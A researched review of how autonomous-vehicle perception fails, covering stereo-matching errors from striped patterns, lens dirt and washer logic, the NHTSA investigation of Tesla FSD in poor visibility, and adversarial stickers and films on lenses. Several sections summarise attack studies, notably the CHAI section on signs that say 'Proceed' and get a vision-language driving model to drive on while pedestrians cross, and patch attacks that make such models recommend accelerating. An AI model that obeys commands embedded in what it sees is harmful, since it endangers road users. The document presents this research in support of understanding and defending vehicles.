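An object can also seem to move closer or farther away without any change to its box. Some vehicles measure distance with a stereo camera, which consists of two cameras side by side. An object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and the difference, known as disparity, is larger for nearby objects:

distance = *f* × *B* / *d*

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the spacing between the cameras and *d* the disparity in pixels. To find *d*, the software takes a small area of one image and searches the other for the best match. One position usually fits much better than the rest on an irregular surface, but on evenly spaced stripes, several positions one stripe apart fit about equally well.

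Suppose *f* is 1,000 pixels, *B* is 0.2 metres and the object is 20 metres away, so the correct disparity is 10 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels, disparities of 5 and 15 pixels also fit. The software would calculate a distance of 40 metres from the first and about 13 metres from the second.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a September announcement from the University of Florida, describes a test of this weakness on a real vehicle. Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system placed part of the patterned vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in conventional matching algorithms and AI models, and with several sensors.

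A small pattern can be enough to cause the matching error, and the announcement notes that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause it by accident. The announcement gives no success rates, distances or lighting conditions, so it is not yet possible to judge how often the attack works or whether a projector is bright enough in daylight. The team will present the full study at a security conference in November 2026. The error affects only systems that compare two views, not models that estimate distance from a single image.

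### When the output is a sentence

Some research systems drive with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text or actions. The software sends the model camera images and a question, such as what the car should do next, and uses the answer to guide the car. An attacker can then optimise a pattern to change the answer directly, without choosing a bounding box to hide or shift.

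In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to make such models report a stop sign that was not there. They could not see inside the commercial models, so they used three public image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. They generated a picture of a stop sign and adjusted a patch until the encoders gave similar numbers for the patched street scene and the stop sign picture. They relied on the patch having a similar effect on the commercial models.

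The researchers tested the patches on 992 photographs, each from a different recorded drive, and asked 12 general-purpose models which object was most likely to influence the car's next decision. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the one the attack intended. The patches succeeded on 10.9% of images for Qwen2.5-VL-max, the lowest rate, and 40.3% for GPT-4o, the highest. Two earlier patch attacks reached at most 8.8% on any model. Reasoning before answering helped only a little, lowering the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 from 14.5% to 12.3%. The most effective of five defences lowered the rate for GPT-4o to 16.8%.

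Each patch covered about 1% of the image and changed each colour value by at most 16 out of 255, so it is hard to notice. It may also be hard to print, because small errors in colour or lighting could erase such small changes. Guo and colleagues tried printed patches in ten real scenes and show one success, but they give no success rate. They left out models built for driving, which they consider too closely fitted to particular datasets. All 12 models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models.

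In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three research driving models with public code, in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, a car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses, and a patch of one square metre fills the advertising panel of a bus shelter. In the other, a car passes a roadside billboard at 85 km/h with a concrete barrier on its right.

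The researchers wrote down the answer they wanted in each case. At the crosswalk, the model should say that the road is clear and the driver should accelerate, and on the highway that the driver should turn right. A text encoder converts the wanted answer and the actual answer into vectors, which point in similar directions if the sentences have similar meanings. With θ as the angle between the two vectors, the loss is

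1 − cos θ

It is zero when the two vectors point the same way. The researchers estimated the gradient from queries alone and said each patch needed about 6,000 queries. If each of the five simulated views of every candidate needed its own query, the total would be 30,000.

The table shows the share of frames in which each model recommended the attacker's action. The last column gives the rate of unsafe recommendations without the attack.

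| Model | Crosswalk | Highway | Both | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 76.0% | 3.8% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 73.5% | 5.1% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 75.0% | 6.3% |

The combined rates are too close to rank the models, since the stated margins of error are 2.4 to 3.1 points. The failures lasted 6 to 8 consecutive frames on average, which is about three seconds or more with frames half a second apart. The attack failed when the patch was more than 30 metres or less than 5 metres away.

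The models' descriptions changed too. Dolphins' descriptions mentioned the pedestrian in 92.3% of frames without the attack and 21.2% with it. Under attack, LeapVAD's descriptions still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames, but the model recommended accelerating in 68.4%, so it did both in at least 16.6%. That suggests a patch can corrupt the decision even when the model has detected the danger. But the researchers only searched the descriptions for words such as "pedestrian", so "no pedestrian" would also count as a mention.

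Fernandez and colleagues do not state how many simulated drives they ran or report a comparison with a random pattern of the same size. The optimiser queried Dolphins, so the high rates for the other two models may be evidence of transfer, though the paper does not present them that way. The results concern recommendations, not crashes.

### A sign that gives orders

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used signs with plain words. In their test case, a car is waiting at a crosswalk while people cross. The car should brake, but an attacker holds up a sign with a command such as "Proceed". Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction reaches the model through the data it processes, not from its user.

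The attack targets DriveLM, a method that runs a vision-language model through a series of questions about six camera images before choosing an action. A separate language model proposed short commands and refined them using the results of earlier attempts. A search program then chose the combination of wording and colours that worked on the most images.

With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the attack succeeded on 81.8% of the images used in the search and 81.9% of new ones. Without a sign, the model made the dangerous choice on only 2.1% of the new images. InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, made the dangerous choice on 54.7% of the search images and 51.3% of the new ones. It also did so on 33.1% of the new images without a sign, so only part of the 51.3% is due to the attack.

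The wording alone did not determine the result. DriveLM with GPT-4o still chose to stop when a sign read "Go Onward". It also chose to stop for one version of "Proceed", but chose to drive on when the same word appeared in slightly different colours.

A patch makes the model compute something false from the image, such as a clear road, whereas with these signs the model reads the words correctly but wrongly treats them as a command. Better vision would not solve this problem and could make it worse. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rate on new images to its better text recognition. A driving model also cannot ignore written words, because it has to follow real detour signs.

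Burbano and colleagues also printed their signs and placed them in front of a small robotic car with a camera. They report a success rate of at least 87% in the best case. Of the three studies of vision-language models, only this one used a real moving vehicle. Guo and colleagues measured their rates on single photographs, and Fernandez and colleagues measured theirs in a simulator.

None of the three groups tested a full-size car controlled by a vision-language model or showed that the models they attacked match those in production cars. In production cars, other software may check the model's answer before the car moves. Stickers on traffic signs worked far less often on real cars than in the original papers. A readable command might lose less of its effect on real cars than a computed pattern, because it only needs a model that reads text and acts on it.

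## Natural dirt on the lens and loss of visibility

Mud, salt and water collect on a car's camera lenses repeatedly in a wet winter, whereas somebody has to design computed patches and signs with commands and put them where a camera will record them. A splash of mud can hide a large part of the road at once, and fog or a low sun can have a similar effect even when the lens is clean.

### Why a speck becomes a smudge

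A road camera focuses on objects many metres away, so anything on the lens or its cover is far out of focus. Light from one point on a distant car arrives as a beam as wide as the lens opening, and the lens focuses it to one point on the sensor. A speck of dust narrower than the opening blocks only part of the beam, so the point on the car still appears in the right place but slightly dimmer. Neighbouring points whose beams cross the same speck are dimmed too, so the speck shows up in the image as a wide, faint smudge.

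For a simple lens focused on the distance, the smudge on the sensor is about this wide:

(*A* + *s*) × *f* / *u*

Here *A* is the width of the lens opening, *s* the width of the speck, *f* the focal length and *u* the distance from the lens to the speck. Suppose the opening is 3 mm wide, the focal length is 6 mm, and a 0.3 mm speck sits on a cover 10 mm in front of the lens. The smudge is then about 2 mm wide, or 660 pixels if each pixel is 3 micrometres wide. But the speck covers only a hundredth of the opening's area, so it dims the image by at most 1%.

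Once the dirt is wider than the opening, it blocks some beams completely. The fully dark area is (*s* − *A*) × *f* / *u* wide, with a soft edge around it.

| Width of the dirt | Most light lost at any point | Width of the fully dark area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm | 1% | none |
| 1 mm | 11% | none |
| 2 mm | 44% | none |
| 6 mm | 100% | 600 pixels |

In this example, a 6 mm lump of mud hides a strip 12 metres wide, more than three highway lanes, at a distance of 40 metres. Real car lenses have several glass elements, so these figures are only a guide. The very wide-angle cameras that cover the area around a car usually have smaller openings, so a smaller speck can black out part of their view. A 1 mm speck is enough to do this when the opening is 0.75 mm.

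Dimming alone does little harm. If lane paint has a brightness of 100 and the asphalt beside it 20, the contrast (the difference divided by the sum) is 0.67. Dust that blocks a tenth of the light lowers the values to 90 and 18, and the contrast stays the same. But dust also scatters light. If scattered sunlight adds 80 to both dimmed values, they become 170 and 98, and the contrast falls to 0.27. A dusty lens can therefore work well in the shade and badly a moment later, when the car turns towards the sun.

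A water drop on flat glass bends light like a small extra lens, with a focal length of about three times the radius of its curved surface. If that radius is 2 mm, the focal length is about 6 mm, the same as that of the camera lens in the example. Light that passes through the drop lands in the wrong place on the sensor, so straight edges bend and blur, though much of the colour remains.

### Two kinds of soiling and an unmeasured loss

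*SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019), an early paper from the car supplier Valeo on detecting dirty lenses, used two classes, opaque and transparent, instead of the four that Beránek and colleagues used later. Its transparent class was broader and included areas where the scene looked bent, as long as its colours were still recognisable. The class doesn't depend on the material, so water counts as opaque if it hides what is behind it. Uřičář and colleagues report many such cases in their recordings.

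The two kinds should cause different errors. A pedestrian who walks behind opaque mud disappears from the software's list of objects. A pedestrian behind a water drop still produces an image, but the outline may be too distorted for the detector to recognize, or the detector may put the bounding box in the wrong place.

It is harder to say how much a given amount of dirt reduces a car's ability to detect objects. Uřičář and colleagues write that soiling degrades cameras much more than other sensors, but they did not run an object detector on clean and dirty images to measure the difference. They also noted in 2019 that nobody had studied how convolutional networks, the usual type for images, behave when dirt covers only part of the view. In these networks, the result at one point in the image can depend on distant pixels, so mud in one corner might affect detections elsewhere.

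An average loss would also hide a lot of variation. A 6 mm lump matters little if it covers the sky and a great deal if it covers the lane ahead, even though it blocks the same share of the image.

### Tiles and coverage scores

Detecting dirt resembles detecting objects, except that dirt has no typical shape. Uřičář and colleagues collected 76,448 images by taking every tenth frame from short video recordings. People drew rough outlines around each dirty area and marked it as opaque or transparent. About half of the training images showed a clean lens.

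Staining a lens by hand and labelling the results takes a lot of work, so the researchers also used a generative adversarial network called CycleGAN to add dirt to clean images. It trains one generator to add dirt and another to remove it, using a set of clean images and a set of dirty ones that don't need to show the same scenes. But the researchers had almost no control over the dirt it produced, and a second method intended to give more control produced poor images. DirtyGAN, a later method from the same research group, generates a pattern of dirt together with a mask that marks its location, so the dirt doesn't have to be labelled by hand.

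The car can keep using the good parts of an image only if the detector's output is more detailed than "clean" or "dirty". *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020), follow-up work from Valeo, divides each image into a four-by-four grid of tiles. For each tile, it calculates the coverage, which is the share of pixels in each of four classes: clean, transparent, semi-transparent and opaque. The four shares add up to 1. In an image of 1,280 by 800 pixels, a tile has 64,000 pixels, so mud over 16,000 of them gives an opaque coverage of 0.25.

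Earlier software gave each tile only its highest-scoring label. Das and colleagues give an example of a tile that scores 47% for clean, 5% for transparent, 13% for semi-transparent and 35% for opaque. The old rule labels it clean, although the three dirty classes add up to 53%. Coverage keeps all four numbers, and the car's software can decide how to use them.

A network in the car then estimates these numbers from each new image. The car already runs a network whose first part, the encoder, turns the image into features for detecting objects and labelling the road. Das and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a small additional module to calculate coverage from the same features. The module runs about ten times as fast as one that labels every pixel, which matters on a cheap, low-power chip.

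The coverage estimates were typically off by about 10 percentage points for every class. If mud covers half of a tile, the software might estimate 40% or 60%, which is accurate enough for deciding whether to wash the lens.

### The dirt it finds and the dirt it misjudges

Das and colleagues also tested the network as a plain classifier that gives each tile one label. Each row of the table covers the tiles of one true class and shows how the network labelled them, across all four cameras.

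| True class | Labelled clean | Labelled transparent | Labelled semi-transparent | Labelled opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Transparent | 1% | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Semi-transparent | 1% | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Opaque | 1% | 2% | 9% | 89% |

The network scored 58% for transparent soiling mainly because it rated thin dirt as worse than it was. It almost never labelled such a tile clean, and if the three dirty classes count as one, it missed only 0.8% of dirty tiles. As a result of this confusion, a car may discard an area of the image it could still have used.

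Thin soiling is hard to grade because it changes the scene only slightly and has no consistent outline or texture. Motion blur at high speed looks much like it, and Uřičář and colleagues found that their network often confused the two. People also disagree about it, particularly where a thin layer shades into a thicker one. Beránek and colleagues later found inconsistent labels in more than a quarter of Valeo's public images, which suggests that some of the network's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

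False alarms are the larger problem for a car. In *SoilingNet*, the tile classifier found over 98% of the soiling on every camera, but only 59% of its alarms on the front camera were correct. Das and colleagues' network wrongly flagged 9% of clean tiles. If those errors were independent, 78% of clean images would have at least one false alarm among their 16 tiles. A car that washed its lens whenever a single tile looked dirty would soon run out of water. Valeo's earlier rule was to wash only when most tiles looked dirty, but mud covering only the tile that shows the lane ahead would not trigger the washer.

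Das and colleagues' network often mistook clouds in a wide sky for opaque soiling, because clouds have the soft, shapeless look of dirt. It made the same mistake with areas that sun glare had overexposed.

These error rates may be too low for unfamiliar roads. The images were taken half a second apart in short recordings, and Das and colleagues do not state that they kept each recording entirely within the training or the test set. If any recording was split between the two, the network may have recognised particular splashes from training. Random changes to the training images, which normally help a network cope with new scenes, lowered its scores. Das and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the data, which rewards memorisation. Results for transparent soiling also differ widely between cameras, with 79% of tiles correct on the right-hand camera and 24% on the left-hand one.

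### Wash, restore, distrust or slow down

Washing is the only response that removes the dirt. Valeo's system sprays the lens with warm water, which also clears ice, and some systems then blow off the remaining drops with air. False alarms waste water from a tank that needs refilling, so Uřičář and colleagues wanted few of them.

Software can also try to restore the image, which is most plausible for transparent soiling, where some of the original scene still reaches the sensor. For opaque soiling, the software has to invent what is missing. Uřičář and colleagues' generator for removing dirt took much longer to train than the one for adding it, because it had to fill in structures that fitted the surroundings. Invented detail may be acceptable on a parking screen, but it is risky for driving because the software could show empty asphalt where a pedestrian is standing.

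A more cautious approach is to lower the confidence of detections in the dirty part of the image, or ignore them, and keep using the rest. Older vision methods process each small tile of the image separately, so a car can switch them off in only the dirty tiles. Neural networks mix information from across the image, so even if the car ignores their output in the dirty tiles, their output elsewhere may be unreliable.

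If too little of the view remains, the car has to slow down or hand over to the driver. Suppose it can detect an obstacle only at distance *D*, brakes at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road, and needs *t* seconds before it starts to brake. It can stop in time only if its speed *v* satisfies

*v* × *t* + *v*² / 14 ≤ *D*

The table gives the highest safe speed when the car's software brakes after half a second and when a driver needs 2.5 seconds, the time Sato and colleagues allowed.

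| Obstacle detectable at | Software brakes after 0.5 s | Driver brakes after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 123 km/h | 86 km/h |
| 50 m | 83 km/h | 51 km/h |
| 30 m | 62 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 15 m | 41 km/h | 19 km/h |

A warning therefore helps only if it comes early. At 72 km/h, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react covers 50 metres before braking and another 29 while braking. A warning one second before an impact comes too late for this driver to brake.

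UN Regulation 157 requires some of these responses from automated lane-keeping systems at Level 3, where the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request. The system must detect conditions that shorten its detection range and compensate for them, for instance by refusing to switch on, slowing down or handing back control. If the driver ignores the request to take over, the car must stop itself.

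UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems. The manufacturer defines the system's boundaries, which include conditions that impair it. When the system detects that it has reached a boundary, it has to notify the driver and end its assistance in a way the driver can manage. A blocked camera can fall under either regulation, but the system can respond only if it detects the blockage. Neither regulation applies in the United States, where the best-documented dispute about this kind of failure is ongoing.

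### Nine Tesla crashes

That dispute concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), the Tesla system that steers, brakes and follows a route while a driver supervises. Despite its name, it is only a Level 2 system. On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation after reports of four crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) says the crashes involved conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one of the crashes, on 28 November 2023, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

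NHTSA first asked whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed the question to Tesla's degradation detection, the software that is supposed to detect when a camera's visibility is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this software in mid-2021, when it began to phase out radar.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Its opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million in 2024. It lists nine incidents, all crashes, which killed one person and injured one.

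In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until just before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's answers. They happened in similar surroundings, and the warning came late or not at all. In each of these additional crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time. Even in those three, an earlier warning would not guarantee that the driver braked, and the update would apparently have changed nothing in the other six. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars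 had it.

Nobody can calculate a crash rate from these numbers, because the notices do not give the distance cars drove with FSD in fog or glare. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. People without driver assistance crash in fog too, so the case for a fault rests on the individual crashes, in which the software was supposed to give a warning but gave it late or not at all.

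NHTSA has not established a defect. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, still refers to an "alleged defect". According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, an upgrade to an engineering analysis means that NHTSA has enough information to suggest a real and significant problem. The agency must complete this stage before it can proceed with a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), which cites Reuters.

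The crashes have not been shown to involve a dirty lens either. In the letter, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, such as matter in the air or a bright light source. It treats ordinary rain separately because wipers can deal with it. Dust in the air and dust on the lens can look much alike in a camera image, but a washer helps only with dust on the lens. Software that mistakes airborne dust for dust on the lens may keep washing a clean lens while the car drives into a dust cloud.

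### Warnings that drivers may have missed

Much of the July letter concerns the time between the first loss of visibility and the driver's response. NHTSA asks how long the software takes to recognise a problem, decide whether to stay engaged, alert the driver and switch itself off. It also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. If made public, Tesla's answers would supply the measurements of lost range that the early soiling papers lack.

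In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In its letter, NHTSA asks for the reasons and for any study of the effect on drivers. The letter doesn't give Tesla's motive, but false alarms may have been one reason, since NHTSA also asks what Tesla has changed to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause. Carmakers face the same trade-off as designers of lens washers, because drivers learn to ignore a chime that sounds too often but are more likely to miss a quieter alert when visibility really is poor.

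Drivers also have to believe that they may need to intervene. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes did not know that the conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they were responsible for preventing a crash. It lists 15 public claims by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video about its problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

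A driverless Tesla taxi has nobody at the wheel to warn, so its software would have to slow down or stop by itself. Late detection would therefore be more dangerous in the taxis than in the cars under investigation, unless Tesla has given the taxis some other safeguard.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Musk's main argument is that a second sensor can make a car less safe. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages he sent to the article's author, Fred Lambert. "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise," Musk wrote, and he said the probability of safety was higher with cameras alone than with cameras and radar.

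A low-resolution radar may have trouble telling a bridge or a roadside sign from a stopped car. If the cameras show a clear road and the radar detects an obstacle, the software has to choose which sensor to rely on, and it will sometimes brake for nothing. If the cameras are nearly always right, adding noisy radar data can do more harm than good.

The argument is weakest in fog and glare, where the cameras are least reliable and one sensor can be wrong while the other is right. Musk conceded part of this when he told Lambert that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but he said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Lambert, who is openly critical of Tesla, replied that such radars did exist, and he now considers them common. Neither claim establishes whether adding one would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

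According to NHTSA's closing notice for the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminated the camera degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light measurements, which can preserve differences in brightness that later processing removes. This could help a great deal when glare is moderate.

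However, once a pixel has reached its maximum value, it cannot register more light, so no software can recover the difference between the sun's reflection and a white van in front of it. Raw measurements also can't restore light from an object that fog or dust blocked before it reached the car. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests, a list of the cars that have the feature, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

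### "Radar Saves Us"

In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the emails, test records and technical reports behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had provided during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to changes in the degradation detection and to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system.

Lambert infers from the title that the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detected dangers that cameras missed. If so, it could show that Tesla knew of a safety gap. But he acknowledges that the contents are unknown, and a title is weak evidence. The document could be one engineer's argument that colleagues later rebutted, or describe an older camera system.

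Tesla was due to answer the whole letter by 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the details of each crash. Tesla had asked for six more weeks to locate and compile the material.

Tesla's answers may never become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for all of an earlier reply, which left no public version. Land Line counted 55 documents on the investigation's web page and found that nearly all were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

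Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes EA26002 as still an open investigation. The article appeared after a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California on 13 October 2026. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD switched on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part, so the crash does not yet add to the evidence on glare, fog and dust.

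## Stickers and films placed on the lens

An attacker can put a pattern on a vehicle's camera lens. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (2023) points out that an attacker who uses a sticker on a road sign has to know which route the victim will take. With a pattern on the lens, the attacker doesn't need to know the route, because the camera records every object through the pattern.

The attacker has to reach the car unobserved, for example while it is parked or in a workshop. The camera records a pattern on the lens as wide, faint smudges, as it does specks of dust, so the fine detail of an ordinary adversarial patch is lost.

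### Six dots, eighteen choices

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, tested how much an attacker can do with smudges alone. They used a transparent sticker with a few small dots. Each opaque dot on the lens becomes a large translucent one in the image, which they modelled as a blend of the scene and the dot's colour:

new pixel = (1 − α) × old pixel + α × γ

α = α_max × exp(−(*D*² / *r*²)^β)

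Here γ is the dot's colour, *D* is the pixel's distance from the dot's centre and *r* is the dot's radius. α_max sets the opacity at the centre, and β sets how sharply the edge falls off. In one of the paper's illustrations, α_max is 0.3, β is 1 and *r* is 40 pixels, so the dot supplies 30% of the colour at its centre, 11% at 40 pixels from the centre and about 0.5% at 80 pixels.

An attacker can't choose all of these values freely. To find out which dots a camera produces, Li and colleagues photographed a scene with and without a dot and adjusted the formula until the simulated dot matched the real one. After doing this for 50 dots, they fixed the radius, opacity and softness. Below a certain size, shrinking the dot on the sticker made the smudge fainter but no narrower.

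The attacker could then choose only each dot's position and one of ten colours for it. Six dots involve 18 choices (12 coordinates and six colours), compared with 30,000 colour values in a patch of 100 by 100 pixels. The attacker also can't set each pixel separately, because all the pixels under a smudge shift towards the same colour, whether or not that helps the attack.

The software searches almost by brute force. For one dot at a time, it tries 2,025 positions in each of the ten colours and keeps the best combination. It goes through the dots repeatedly until the loss stops improving, then uses the gradient to fine-tune their positions. The loss covers many photographs of one kind of object, because the dots stay in place on the lens while the object can appear anywhere behind them.

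The restrictions made the attack much less successful. When Li and colleagues ran the optimiser without limits on radius, opacity and colour, one pattern made a classifier label 83% of street-sign photos "projector". But the pattern was conspicuous, and its colours could not be printed on a transparent sticker. With six realistic dots, the attack on street signs had an average success rate of 33% across 50 randomly chosen labels.

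### Keyboards, street signs and a coffee mug

Li and colleagues then put real stickers on a camera and filmed objects from different angles and distances. They had full access to the classifier, ResNet-50, a standard network trained on everyday photographs. Each row of the table covers one video of 1,000 frames.

| Object | Label the attacker wanted | Frames with that label | Frames labelled correctly | Frames with another label |
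|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Computer mouse | 54.8% | 27.1% | 18.1% |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 52.2% | 32.0% | 15.8% |
| Street sign | Guitar pick | 60.5% | 19.4% | 20.1% |
| Street sign | Envelope | 52.5% | 22.2% | 25.3% |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 42.7% | 33.0% | 24.3% |

The sticker produced the chosen label in about 52% of frames on average. Some labels were easy targets because they were related to the real object, such as "space bar" for a keyboard. But the label with the highest rate was "guitar pick" for a street sign, which has no such connection.

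The drop in correct labels is harder to interpret, because the published results include no matching videos without a sticker. The network recognised only 64% of street signs in ordinary test photographs taken without a sticker, so the sticker did not cause every error. The attacker's chosen labels are better evidence of the sticker's effect, because the same network never called a keyboard a mouse or a street sign a guitar pick in unaltered images.

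The 49.6% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from a digital test with ten dots, whereas the physical stickers had six. The test measured how often the dots made an image classifier mistake keyboards for computer mice, and a single well-placed dot did so 27.9% of the time.

These results don't show how a sticker on the lens would affect an autonomous vehicle. The network labelled whole images without having to locate objects in them. Li and colleagues computed each sticker for one kind of object, and they give no figures for other objects filmed through it.

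Other objects in the scene matter more when the attack targets an object detector, as in *The Translucent Patch* (2021) by Zolfi and colleagues. A sticker meant to hide stop signs also covers the camera's view of cars and pedestrians, and a car that stops detecting anything soon attracts attention. An attacker can add a term to the loss function that penalises changes in the detection of other objects. But because the attacker can vary only a few features of the sticker, this probably makes the stop sign harder to hide.

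*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, describes an attack that places a coloured film between the lens and the object. A film of one even colour gives an attacker fewer choices than a set of dots. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* instead uses a transparent display that changes its pattern to suit the object in view. One pattern no longer has to work on every object, but the display needs a sensor or a remote operator to identify what the camera is about to record.

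### A film that turns the view

Dots and coloured films change the colours that reach the sensor. In August 2026, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich presented a film that changes the direction of the light instead. Their paper on this "perspective-shift attack" won the best paper award at VehicleSec, a conference on vehicle security, according to USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026).

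The film bends light by a fixed angle, so the camera records a sharp picture of the wrong part of the scene. The effect is much like turning the camera on its mount without adjusting the software to match. If the shift is 20°, an object 10 metres straight ahead appears about 3.4 metres to one side, nearly the width of a highway lane. At 50 metres the error is about 17 metres.

Lidar is vulnerable for the same reason. A laser pulse bends on its way out and again on its way back, so the sensor measures roughly the right distance but records it in the direction it aimed the pulse. This can cause errors in lidar odometry, which estimates the car's own movement by comparing successive scans. If the whole scan turned by 20°, a car driving 10 metres straight ahead would seem to have moved 3.4 metres sideways.

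Calipari and colleagues tested the attack in a digital simulation, in the laboratory and on a research vehicle. A shift of 20° significantly affected lidar odometry and camera-based lane detection, and they warn that it could send a car into the opposite lane. The positions of detected objects changed, but the detector's confidence in them barely did, as one would expect, since a shifted pedestrian still looks like a pedestrian.

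The abstract gives no figures for the errors in lane position or estimated movement, and it describes the drift into the opposite lane as a possible consequence. In *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, Laskov (2026) stresses that the attacker has to touch the sensor, but adds that both sensors are accessible from outside the car.

### Cracked glass and a suspicious improvement

Accidental damage can also distort the view. Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari (2024), in *Generating camera failures as a class of physics-based adversarial examples*, simulated how stress spreads through glass from a point of impact and turned the result into pictures of cracks. They also trained a network to imitate the simulation, and collected 65 pictures of real broken glass, which they shifted and flipped to make 10,000. Despite the paper's title, the cracks are random damage, because nobody optimised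 them to mislead a model.

The researchers laid the patterns over photographs and ran YOLOv8, a public object detector. They scored only objects under a crack. The table shows average precision, out of 100, on street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset. A detection counted if its box overlapped the true one by at least half.

| Object | No crack | Real broken glass | Simulated cracks | Cracks from the network |
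|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 59.0 | 50.7 | 57.7 | 44.5 |
| Truck | 12.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 33.3 |
| Pedestrian | 25.6 | 69.7 | 17.8 | 83.1 |

Cars became somewhat harder to detect, as expected. But the score for pedestrians nearly tripled under real broken glass and more than tripled under the network's cracks, which, taken literally, would mean that a cracked lens helps a car detect people.

A scoring problem is more likely. The score for trucks under the network's cracks is exactly 33.33 at all three overlap thresholds, which suggests that very few trucks were counted. If the pedestrians under the cracks were also few, or unusually close and easy to detect, their score could rise for reasons unrelated to the glass. The scores on everyday photographs also look odd. Even without a crack, the detector scored only 1.15 for people at the loosest threshold, far below what such detectors normally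 achieve.

The cracks were also overlaid on the images. On a real lens, a crack would be far out of focus and might scatter light across much of the frame. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a car with a broken lens would perform.

### Computed scratches against random ones

Some lens attacks imitate natural soiling. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), another survey, describes translucent stickers printed with raindrop-like patterns. These only partly resemble real drops, because water bends light while printed ink mostly tints or blocks it.

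To show that the computed arrangement matters, an attack that puts dots on the lens has to cause more errors than the same number of equally large and opaque dots placed at random. Otherwise, the attack may work only because it dirties the lens. Even a single randomly placed dot can make a network misclassify an image, and Li and colleagues chose the ten colours whose dots did so most often.

He and colleagues made a similar comparison for their scratches on camera covers, which turn bright lights into streaks. The optimiser chose only the angle and position of two straight scratches, four numbers in all, to make a vehicle seem closer or farther away. The table shows how much the estimated distance changed for three single-image models, tested digitally on recorded street scenes.

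| Model | Time | Random scratches, mean | Computed to look closer | Computed to look farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | Day | −3.0% | −20.3% | +14.3% |
| MonoDepth2 | Night | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | Day | −1.1% | −15.7% | +11.5% |
| md4all | Night | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | Day | −0.6% | −9.3% | +5.0% |
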